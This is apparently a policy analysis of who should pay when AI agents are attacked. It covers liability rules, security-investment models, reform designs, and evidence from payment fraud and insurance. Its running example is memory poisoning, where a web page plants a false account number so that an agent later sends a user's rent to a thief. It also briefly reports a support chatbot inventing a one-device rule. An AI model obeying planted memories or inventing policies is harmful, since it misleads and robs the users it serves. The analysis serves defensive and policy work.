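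A $100 cap on liability per victim barely changes what the vendor spends on security. If users do not confirm payments, the vendor owes $100 to each of 20,000 victims, or $2 million. The defence would reduce that by $1.5 million, far less than it costs. If users do confirm payments, the vendor's liability falls to $1 million and the defence is even harder to justify. For a $20-a-month subscriber, most caps in vendors' actual terms are about this size.

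Under negligence, a court would compare the $5 million cost of the defence with the $15 million it saves and find that a reasonable vendor would have adopted it. A vendor without the defence could owe the full $20 million, since a precaution that stops three attacks in four would probably have stopped any particular one. A vendor with the defence owes nothing, so it spends the $5 million, and the 5,000 people attackers still rob each bear their own $1,000 loss.

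Strict liability leads to the same defence but makes the vendor bear the remaining $5 million in losses. The vendor would pay $5 million for security and $5 million to victims, instead of the $20 million it would owe without the defence. If it passes these costs on, each user pays $10 more a year. Under negligence, each user would pay $5 more and face a 1-in-200 chance of losing $1,000, which also averages $5. The average cost to users is the same under both rules, but the extra $5 charged under strict liability is in effect an insurance premium, which most people would rather pay than risk losing $1,000.

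The last row shows that a moderate deduction for user fault need not weaken the vendor's incentive. The vendor would owe $3.75 million with the defence, compared with $15 million without it. Users still do not confirm, because confirming would take $4 of their time to avoid an average loss of $1.25. A court that weighed costs correctly would deduct nothing, since confirmations are not worth their cost once the defence exists. If the court instead rejected every claim from a user who had not confirmed, users would confirm to protect their claims, and the total would rise to $11.5 million.

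### How the two main rules differ in practice

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added that the two rules also differ in how much of a risky activity people engage in. Under negligence, a careful vendor's price leaves out the losses its defence fails to prevent. Suppose automatic payments are worth $7 a year to someone who has never heard of memory poisoning. That person would pay the extra $5, although the service costs $10 once the average loss is included. Under strict liability, the price would include the full $10, and the person would keep paying bills by hand. A user who understood the risk would make the right choice under either rule.

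A negligence rule is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to know what a defence costs and how well it works. They can penalise only the failures that someone brings to their attention, and outsiders may never learn that a vendor had a promising idea for a safer memory system and chose not to pursue it. Negligence gives that vendor little reason to pursue the idea, and the vendor's research could later help a plaintiff prove that a better design was possible. A strictly liable vendor saves money whenever it prevents a theft, whether or not a court would have expected the precaution.

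The difference is smaller in American product liability, where courts often consider whether a design was reasonable. Negligence can also work when information is imperfect. Ryan Calo told Axios that it can still push AI makers to strengthen testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### When few victims recover

Both rules give vendors less reason to spend on security when victims do not collect compensation. Under strict liability, the defence prevents $15 million in losses but saves the vendor only the share victims would have recovered, so it pays for itself only if more than one victim in three would recover. If users already confirmed their payments, the defence would prevent only $7.5 million in losses, and more than two victims in three would have to recover.

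Under negligence, a slightly smaller share of successful claims is enough to make the vendor invest. Having the defence frees it from all $20 million of liability, so it invests if more than one victim in four would recover damages. But victims must prove that the vendor was careless, so fewer of them may recover than under strict liability.

Either share could be hard to reach because these attacks are difficult to notice and prove. If one victim in ten recovers damages, strict liability exposes the vendor to $2 million, the same amount as the $100 cap does.

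### The Gordon-Loeb formula

Vendors can usually choose between many levels of security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Their formula for the net benefit of spending is:

Net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Here z is the amount spent, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without any extra spending, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds after the company spends z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss without extra spending is therefore v × L. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

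To get an actual amount, one has to assume how quickly spending reduces the risk. In one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb examined, S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. Setting β to 1, and choosing α so that $5 million prevents 75% of losses as in the hypothetical, gives these results when users do not confirm payments:

| What the vendor would owe without a defence | Most profitable spending | Losses prevented |
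|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million, as with the $100 cap | $160,000 | 9% |
| $6.7 million, if one victim in three recovers | $1.7 million | 50% |
| $20 million, if every victim recovers | $4.1 million | 71% |

Liability leads vendors to spend more on security because a company's potential loss, as Gordon and Loeb define it, includes only its own losses. A vendor counts money stolen from users only if the law or the vendor's reputation turns the theft into a cost for the vendor. Gordon and Loeb showed that a larger potential loss justifies more spending for every curve relating spending to breach probability that meets their assumptions, provided the company should be spending anything at all.

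The paper's better-known result is that, for both families of curves, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A vendor expecting to pay $20 million should therefore spend at most about $7.4 million. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds more generally, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it does not. Willemson built a curve that meets all the original assumptions and justifies spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised the figure to nearly 100%.

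The 37% figure is also a poor budget rule for vendors because Gordon and Loeb assumed that security has no additional fixed costs, so that even a small payment would buy some protection. Rebuilding an agent's memory so that every entry is labeled with its source is a large project, and completing only 5% of it may protect nobody.

In their second family of curves, protecting very vulnerable information becomes so expensive that the company should spend little or nothing on it. This fits agents when the vendor cannot stop an attack at a reasonable price. The vendor might then respond to liability by limiting what the agent may do, for example by lowering the amount of money it can send without asking.

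### Why customers do not simply choose the safer agent

In the hypothetical, the defence costs $5 per user and reduces each user's average loss from $20 to $5. The defence is deep inside the software, where users can't see it, so a rival could leave it out, charge less and make the same claims about safety. If users could see which agent had the defence, they would pay for it, and the vendor would need no legal pressure to provide it.

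*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models security spending by companies that handle their clients' money and data. An attacker first chooses whether the attack will mainly hurt the company or its clients. Companies then set their security spending and fees, and clients choose a company. If clients cannot observe the spending, companies have no reason to protect them, so the attacker targets the clients. Companies provide much more security when clients can observe the spending, because clients then pay for it.

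In the model, independent ratings improve security, but not to the level clients would get if they could observe spending directly. An attacker who hurt only clients would give companies a reason to improve their security and pay for a rating to advertise it. The attacker therefore directs some of the harm at the companies, which then have enough reason to invest without buying a rating. Ahnert and colleagues found that a regulator could eliminate the shortfall either by setting a minimum standard or by making companies bear all their clients' losses. The model concerns financial companies, but a thief who takes a user's rent without costing the vendor anything benefits from the same weakness.

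In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer if it fails. He observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer from viruses but hardly $1 to stop it from being used to attack a large company. The Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that companies may rationally spend too little on security when others bear part of the harm.

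*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents. If several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. Current law can hold liable the person who approves an agent's last step, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error.

Reputation can replace some of this missing pressure when customers see a failure and know whose product caused it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how a customer service chatbot at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many customers cancelled, and the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Amazon also acted quickly in 2021 after news reports that its Alexa assistant had suggested that a child touch a coin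 to the prongs of a half-inserted plug.

A stolen rent payment is less visible. Suppose each user in the hypothetical pays $240 a year and every victim cancels. The defence would prevent 15,000 cancellations and save $3.6 million in revenue, which is less than the defence costs. Reputational damage would justify the defence only if victims also persuaded others to leave, which is unlikely if they blame themselves or the bank. Published attack tests make security somewhat easier to observe, but companies test in different ways, so users cannot easily compare the results.

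### What models of software and AI suppliers add

The hypothetical has one vendor and simplifies its users' behaviour. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared three policies for software on networks: making vendors pay for users' losses, making them pay users' costs of installing security updates, and having the government set security standards. Their results depended heavily on the likelihood of zero-day attacks, which exploit a weakness before the vendor can issue a fix.

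In their model, making vendors liable for losses did not improve overall welfare in the short run. In the long run, when vendors could invest in safer software, it could increase both investment and welfare if zero-day attacks were unlikely enough. Even then, government standards could work better. If zero-day attacks were common and updates fairly cheap to install, the best policy was to make vendors pay part of the cost of updating.

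These results suggest that more liability does not always produce better security. They fit some agents better than others. A user who runs OpenClaw at home has to install updates, much as users in the model do. The vendor of a cloud-based agent can install a fix for everyone overnight, so users have no updating costs for the vendor to share. New wording hidden in a web page can still resemble a zero-day attack, and a standard written for last year's attacks may not stop it.

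*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates its fees, and then each customer can add its own safety training. The analysis covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. Accidents become less likely as the amount of safety training data grows, following the same mathematical formula as one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches.

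Competition leads the developer's customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model to everyone else. Making the developer directly liable for accidents has a limited effect, because it can recover the expected cost through its fees. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and may drive the developer out of the market.

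Holding the vendor of a personal agent liable may not be enough to make the agent secure. A model's resistance to hidden instructions benefits every vendor that uses the model, and a small vendor has little power to demand improvements from the model's developer. Vendor liability still matters for memory and payments, which the vendor designs itself.

### Prices, features and careless users

In the hypothetical, users are better off on average with vendor liability, even though it raises the price by as much as $10 a year. Without it, they bear an average of $14 each in losses and time. Vendors' objection that liability raises prices has more force for users with little to lose. A student with $300 in the bank would pay the same $10 as someone with $30,000 but could never lose as much. Vendors could address this by charging less for agents with low spending limits.

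Liability could also lead vendors to remove useful features or add too many confirmations. A strictly liable vendor could save $2.5 million by making users confirm every payment, even though the confirmations would take up $4 million worth of users' time. Competition should limit this, because users notice constant questions far more easily than weak security, and most would rather pay $2.50 more a year for an agent that interrupts them less. The risk is greater with free agents, whose vendors cannot charge for a feature that users value. However, removing automatic payments is the right result if they are worth less to users than the combined cost of the resulting thefts and the precautions against them.

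Full compensation might make users careless. That does no harm in the hypothetical, because asking users for confirmation is not worthwhile once the vendor has its defence. It would do harm if the agent asked only about new accounts and users ignored the questions because they expected a refund. Reducing compensation for clear carelessness would preserve their reason to check. Users also have a reason to be careful because compensation usually doesn't cover everything victims lose, such as time, peace of mind or irreplaceable photos.

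Shared liability has long had support in computer security. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Information Security and Externalities* that software vendors should bear some of the liability, but not all of it, and that the attacker, the author of the attack tool and the owner of the network should share the rest. At the time, Schneier wrote, the network owner was bearing the whole cost. Users can contribute only a limited amount, however. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that a country can't rely on them to create demand for better software because the average user's security habits are too poor.

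### Small vendors and vendors that cannot pay

A $5 million defence costs $5 per user for a vendor with a million users and $50 for one with 100,000. Since it prevents $15 of losses per user, it is worth buying only for a vendor with more than about 333,000 users. Under strict liability, a smaller vendor would skip the defence and might have to close, because it would pay victims an average of $20 per user, twice the million-user vendor's total cost per user.

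Exempting small vendors would leave their users to bear the $20. It would be better for small vendors to share the cost, for example by buying the defence from a specialist or from the model developer. The law could also set lower requirements for agents that can spend only small sums.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would hold agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose agents working in the same field. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies that have less money and build less reliable ones. Basing the standard on what an agent can do would reduce this problem, because an agent that sets medicine doses would face the same requirements whether its vendor called it a medical agent or a general assistant.

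Strict liability can give a vendor with little money a weaker incentive to invest in security than negligence does. Suppose a vendor has only $8 million, including this year's revenue. Under strict liability, it would face $20 million in claims without the defence, or $10 million in defence costs and remaining claims with it. It would go bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by investing. Under negligence, it could spend $5 million on the defence, owe victims nothing and keep $3 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) discusses the general difficulty as the judgment-proof problem.

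Lawmakers could require vendors to hold enough capital or insurance to pay foreseeable claims. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. To encourage spending on security, insurers would have to charge insecure vendors more, since a vendor has no reason to buy a defence that doesn't lower its premium.

### Designs for reform

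Haykel divides proposals for AI agents into a "stick" of ordinary liability, a "carrot" of immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose more, and a "net" of funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. The table applies several versions of these proposals to the hypothetical vendor. The row on multiplied damages assumes that only one victim in five recovers damages.

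| Design | What the vendor does | Who bears the losses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour with a demanding audit | Builds the defence | 5,000 victims bear $5 million |
| Safe harbour with a weak checklist | Meets the checklist | Victims bear $18 million |
| Fund with equal charges for every vendor | Does not build the defence | All vendors share $20 million |
| Fund with charges based on each vendor's losses | Builds the defence | The vendor pays $5 million through the fund |
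| Strict liability for agents that pay without asking | Builds the defence or makes the agent ask | The vendor, unless asking takes the agent outside the rule |
| Strict liability with damages multiplied by five | Builds the defence | 1,000 victims get $5,000 each and 4,000 get nothing |

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. Vendors would know in advance what the law requires, and courts would not have to decide after an incident how an agent's memory should have been designed. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber presents a similar argument from the lawyer Jim Dempsey, who says that deciding software security one lawsuit at a time would be too slow and complicated. He favours clear rules about what companies must and must not do.

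The value of a safe harbour depends on the standard vendors must meet to qualify. Suppose a $1 million checklist prevents only 10% of thefts. A vendor that completes it escapes up to $20 million of liability and has no reason to spend $5 million on the real defence, while users bear $18 million in losses. Even a good standard needs frequent updates, because attackers adapt to defences. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) separates the question of who defines the standard and who checks compliance from the question of what kind of liability to impose. An industry body that earns fees from the companies it certifies would have a reason to keep its audits easy.

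No-fault funds are best at helping victims quickly. The United States finances one for vaccine injuries with a tax on each dose. A fund for agents could refund stolen rent without making the user prove carelessness or find the page that planted the memory. It would still need to check claims, since a dishonest user could send $1,000 to a friend and blame the agent.

Funds can weaken vendors' incentive to prevent harm, however, if every vendor pays the same. If ten vendors of equal size each pay a tenth of the fund's costs, a vendor that builds the defence and reduces payments to victims by $15 million lowers its own contribution by only $1.5 million. Basing each vendor's charge on its own users' losses would restore the incentive. The fund would then need to know which agent caused each loss, so vendors would have to keep much the same records that a court would want.

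Limiting strict liability to some agents would focus the rule on the greatest dangers. Weil and colleagues recommend it for a subset of AI harms. A legislature could apply it to agents that, without asking the user, send money to new accounts, delete files or change medicine doses. Some vendors would avoid the rule by making the agent ask first, which may be the change lawmakers want. Yao favours examining how the user and agent divided the decisions, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that interaction is unavailable.

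A damages multiplier corrects for victims who never collect damages. If only one in five collects, ordinary strict liability exposes the vendor to $4 million, and the defence saves it only $3 million. Multiplying each award by five raises the exposure back to $20 million. Tripling awards, as North Carolina's consumer statute does, would also make the defence worth paying for, because it would then save the vendor $9 million.

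Multipliers do nothing for the four victims in five who get no money, and they give people more reason to make false claims. Courts would also have to estimate how many victims go uncompensated. Juries award punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few such awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. Weil and colleagues want larger punitive damages to deter disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for, a problem that thefts of $1,000 do not raise.

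Helping more victims recover their losses would improve both compensation and prevention. If better records and simpler procedures raised the share who recover from one in five to one in two, strict liability would expose the vendor to $10 million in claims. The defence would save it $7.5 million of that, so the vendor would build it even without multiplied damages, and half of the remaining 5,000 victims would get their money back instead of a fifth. Lawmakers could also combine designs, for example by letting an audit protect a vendor from multiplied damages but not from refunding the money its users lost. That would reward good security without leaving victims to bear the losses from attacks that still succeed.

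## Evidence from payment fraud, data breaches and insurance

The calculations so far assume that vendors respond to liability by carefully calculating their costs. Payment fraud and data breaches offer some evidence of how real companies respond, because courts, regulators and card networks have changed who bears these losses several times, though none of the changes involved an AI agent.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

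As cash machines spread, American and British customers complained to their banks about withdrawals they said they had not made. After an American court believed a customer over the bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks usually refused to pay. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's study from the early 1990s, describes how these banks accused customers of lying, or told them that they were mistaken or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

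Anderson credits the American rule with encouraging security technology such as encryption and video cameras. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. In Britain, bank employees who stole cards and PINs knew that they were unlikely to be caught. The withdrawals were usually made near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they could not look for patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors occurred in no more than two in three million transactions. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

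This comparison is suggestive but weak. Anderson gives no fraud rates that allow a direct comparison of the two countries, and the customers suing the British banks had hired him as an expert. Liability did not make American banks take every precaution either. By late 1990 only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought security modules, the protected computers that card networks expected banks to use for handling PINs.

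A dispute between a bank and a customer over a transaction the customer did not knowingly make closely resembles one over a compromised agent. In both, the company holds the records and the customer has to explain the transaction. An agent vendor that dismisses every complaint as user error may never learn that one web page has planted the same account number in 500 agents. But the banks ran the whole system, whereas an agent vendor may depend on another company's model and on a bank it does not control.

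### The switch to chip cards

Criminals can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, but copying a chip is much harder. Until 2015, the American bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. Since October 2015, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) explain, the merchant has borne it if the genuine card had a chip and the merchant's terminal could not read chips. The card networks enforce this rule by taking the money back from the merchant, so nobody has to sue.

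Merchants' share of fraud losses rose significantly after the change. Chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person spending on credit and ordinary debit cards in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

The effect on fraud is less clear. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reports Mastercard's finding that counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished switching to chip cards. That figure excludes retailers that were further behind, which criminals could still target. The Kansas City Fed (2025) found that results for debit cards nationwide differed between two types of network. On networks that approve and settle a payment in a single message, usually with a PIN, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 4.4 cents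 in 2017, then fell to 1.7 cents in 2021. It did not decline on networks that use two messages.

Fraudsters could have moved online, where a chip offers no protection, but another Kansas City Fed briefing found no significant increase in the rate of debit card fraud in online and other remote payments after 2015. It suggests that criminals had little reason to move because they could still use counterfeit cards in shops. Fraud may therefore have stayed in shops partly because the rule failed to stop counterfeiting there.

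The rule took effect nationwide at once, while banks were issuing millions of chip cards, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the cards. The networks also postponed the deadline for petrol stations from 2017 to October 2020 because replacing their equipment would cost more and take longer, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

A similar rule for agents would make the vendor pay whenever its agent sent money to a new account without asking the user. Whether this happened is easy to check, like the presence of a chip reader. A rule that made vendors liable for "inadequate resistance to prompt injection" would lead to the disputes about reasonable care that the card networks avoided.

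### Breach notification laws

American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. These laws make a breach more expensive and embarrassing for a company, though they do not themselves require it to compensate anyone. Schneier explains in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the added expense and embarrassment should encourage companies to spend more on preventing breaches.

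States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, which was not statistically significant, according to Schneier and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*.

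This is the best-designed of the four studies because it compares states, but that comparison could understate the effect. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without such a law. People who receive a notice may be more likely to report identity theft, which would mask part of any real decline. The average may also hide differences between the laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* presents later research by Aniket Kesari, who notes that some laws also require companies to inform regulators and that the laws differ in who can enforce them.

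A notice could be more useful to the user of a compromised agent than to the victim of an ordinary breach. Someone whose Social Security number has leaked cannot get it back. In the rent example, the attacker plants the false account number three weeks before the payment, so a vendor that discovered the attack and warned its users within that time could prevent the theft.

### Britain's refunds for deceived payments

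The closest precedent is Britain's compulsory refund scheme for people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, which began in October 2024. Companies that had signed an earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of these losses in 2023, while most others refunded far less. The new scheme covered both groups and, for the first time, made the companies that received the stolen money share the cost of refunds.

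Victims have clearly benefited. In the first 18 months, companies returned £316 million, or 88% of the losses that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Whether the scheme has also reduced fraud is disputed:

| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, for the regulator | Domestic scams against consumers, by the date of the scam | Losses 21% lower in the first year than in 2023 |
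| UK Finance, the banks' trade association | All deceived payments, by the date the bank closed the case | Losses up 19% in 2025 and 22% in the first half of 2026 |

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that scam losses fell by £73 million a year. Payment companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and running the scheme, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The total cost of refunds did not change, because losses fell but companies refunded a larger share of them.

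The companies with the most to lose from the new rule improved the most. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. One company told Frontier Economics that its chief executive had ordered a review because it might have to pay refunds. The company began holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

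However, the worst performers also had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better the next year anyway. Because the rule applied to every company at once, Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics also studied only the first year and could not yet assess the effect on investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

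That delay explains much of the disagreement with the banks, since many of the cases they closed in 2025 involved older thefts. It explains less of the latest increase. Cases rose by 25% in the first half of 2026, and about 69% of them were purchase scams, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Victims usually notice quickly when something they bought does not arrive. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the scheme has helped victims but argues that refunds are not stopping the fraud.

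Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the scheme does not cover. Losses from international payment scams were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. If the scheme caused all the increase, its net benefit could disappear, even after allowing for scams that victims have yet to report. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but that growth had begun before the regulator settled the rules. An agent that can choose how to pay would make this shift easier, because an attacker could plant a preference for cryptocurrency along with the false account number.

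Refunds do not seem to have made customers careless. Companies rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, although some told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use. Customers may become less careful if more of them learn about the scheme, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew it existed. If a vendor advertised a refund guarantee to all its users, more of them might stop checking payments.

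### What a bank can do that a vendor cannot

A bank can hold a suspicious transfer, and the receiving bank can freeze the account, but the sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund. A vendor can make its agent wait before paying, but after the money has left, the vendor usually has to ask a bank for help. It cannot retrieve a leaked tax file or undo an injury, and it may be able to restore a deleted photo archive only if it kept a copy.

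Banks can also spread refunds across millions of customers and many sources of income. A large AI company could do the same, but a start-up with 20,000 subscribers might not survive a month of unusually high refunds.

The British scheme also shows a drawback of making only some of the companies involved liable. According to Business Quarter, 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms, which do not have to contribute to refunds. Banks want technology companies to help pay for fraud prevention. If an agent sends a British user's rent to a thief and the bank refunds it, the agent's vendor likewise pays nothing. The bank cannot fix the agent's memory, though it can improve its checks on new accounts.

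### What insurers exclude and what they sell

A vendor that cannot pay for its users' losses could buy insurance, and its insurer would then have a reason to demand better security. Insurers did this after ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, when many refused to cover companies that protected important accounts with only a password. But Weil and colleagues point out that companies buy liability insurance because they expect to be held liable. A vendor whose terms limit each claim to $240 has little to insure unless courts set the limit aside.

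Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

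These exclusions affect different losses. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so Verisk's wording could leave a vendor uninsured against a claim over the wrong medicine dose. The stolen rent would more likely fall under professional liability, also called errors and omissions cover, where Berkley's exclusion applies. A leaked tax file would probably fall under cyber insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society article similarly assigns leaked credentials to cyber insurance and a settlement offer sent to the wrong person to errors and omissions.

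Other companies sell cover specifically for AI:

- Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.
- Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses the AI system first, and the policy can pay when the system later performs worse than it did in that assessment.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, combines insurance with a security standard called AIUC-1. Certified companies must have their agents tested against attacks at least every three months and must restrict unsafe actions.

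Conditions like these could improve security, depending on what the policy covers and what the tests look for. A policy that pays when average accuracy falls might not cover the lost rent payment, because a compromised agent can do everything correctly except one payment. A test that looks only for immediate misbehaviour would miss a planted memory that the agent does not use for three weeks. To catch it, testers would have to plant a false memory, start new sessions and then ask the agent to make a payment.

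All three products are for businesses and help a user only indirectly, by making it more likely that a vendor can pay a successful claim. The closest consumer product is personal cyber insurance, which some home insurers sell as an extra and which often covers online fraud. Its wording can lead to the same dispute as bank refunds. One policy may cover transfers made by someone who broke into the account, and another may cover a policyholder whom a fraudster deceived. In the rent example, nobody broke into the account and the fraudster deceived only the agent, so an insurer could reject the claim under either policy.

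A vendor could avoid this problem by promising refunds itself and insuring the cost. The British bank TSB guaranteed refunds to fraud victims before the law required them, and Frontier Economics reports an estimated refund rate of 80% for TSB, the second highest in the market.

### Why agents are hard to insure

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. Suppose it has followed 1,000 agents for a year and seen no thefts. The true yearly rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. For a vendor with a million users and an average loss of $1,000, the expected yearly cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3 million. More data would narrow the range, but vendors replace their models every few months and attackers change their methods, so old figures soon become less useful. Many thefts may also go unrecorded. The Casualty Actuarial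 Society article adds that agents do not always behave the same way twice, which makes it harder to learn from any one incident.

A harder problem is that one flaw can affect every user at once. Suppose the earlier vendor's million users each have a 2% chance of losing $1,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always be within about $400,000 of $20 million, so the insurer can charge slightly more than $20 million. If instead there is a 2% chance each year of a single attack that takes $1,000 from every user, the average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year with an attack.

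Insurers normally reduce such risks by covering many different companies. That works poorly here because a few developers supply the models behind many agents. Weil and colleagues warn that one model's failure could affect many applications. An insurer that covers ten vendors using the same model may face claims from all ten at the same time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

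An insurer can protect itself by limiting the total it will pay. If that limit were $50 million, each of the million victims would get $50 towards a $1,000 loss. The insurer could also require the vendor to limit the possible losses. If agents needed a user's approval to send more than a total of $200 a year to new accounts, an attack on all million users could take at most $200 million in unapproved payments. Releasing updates to a few users first would limit the damage from a newly introduced flaw. An insurer can check that both precautions are in place without predicting how well the model will resist the next attack.
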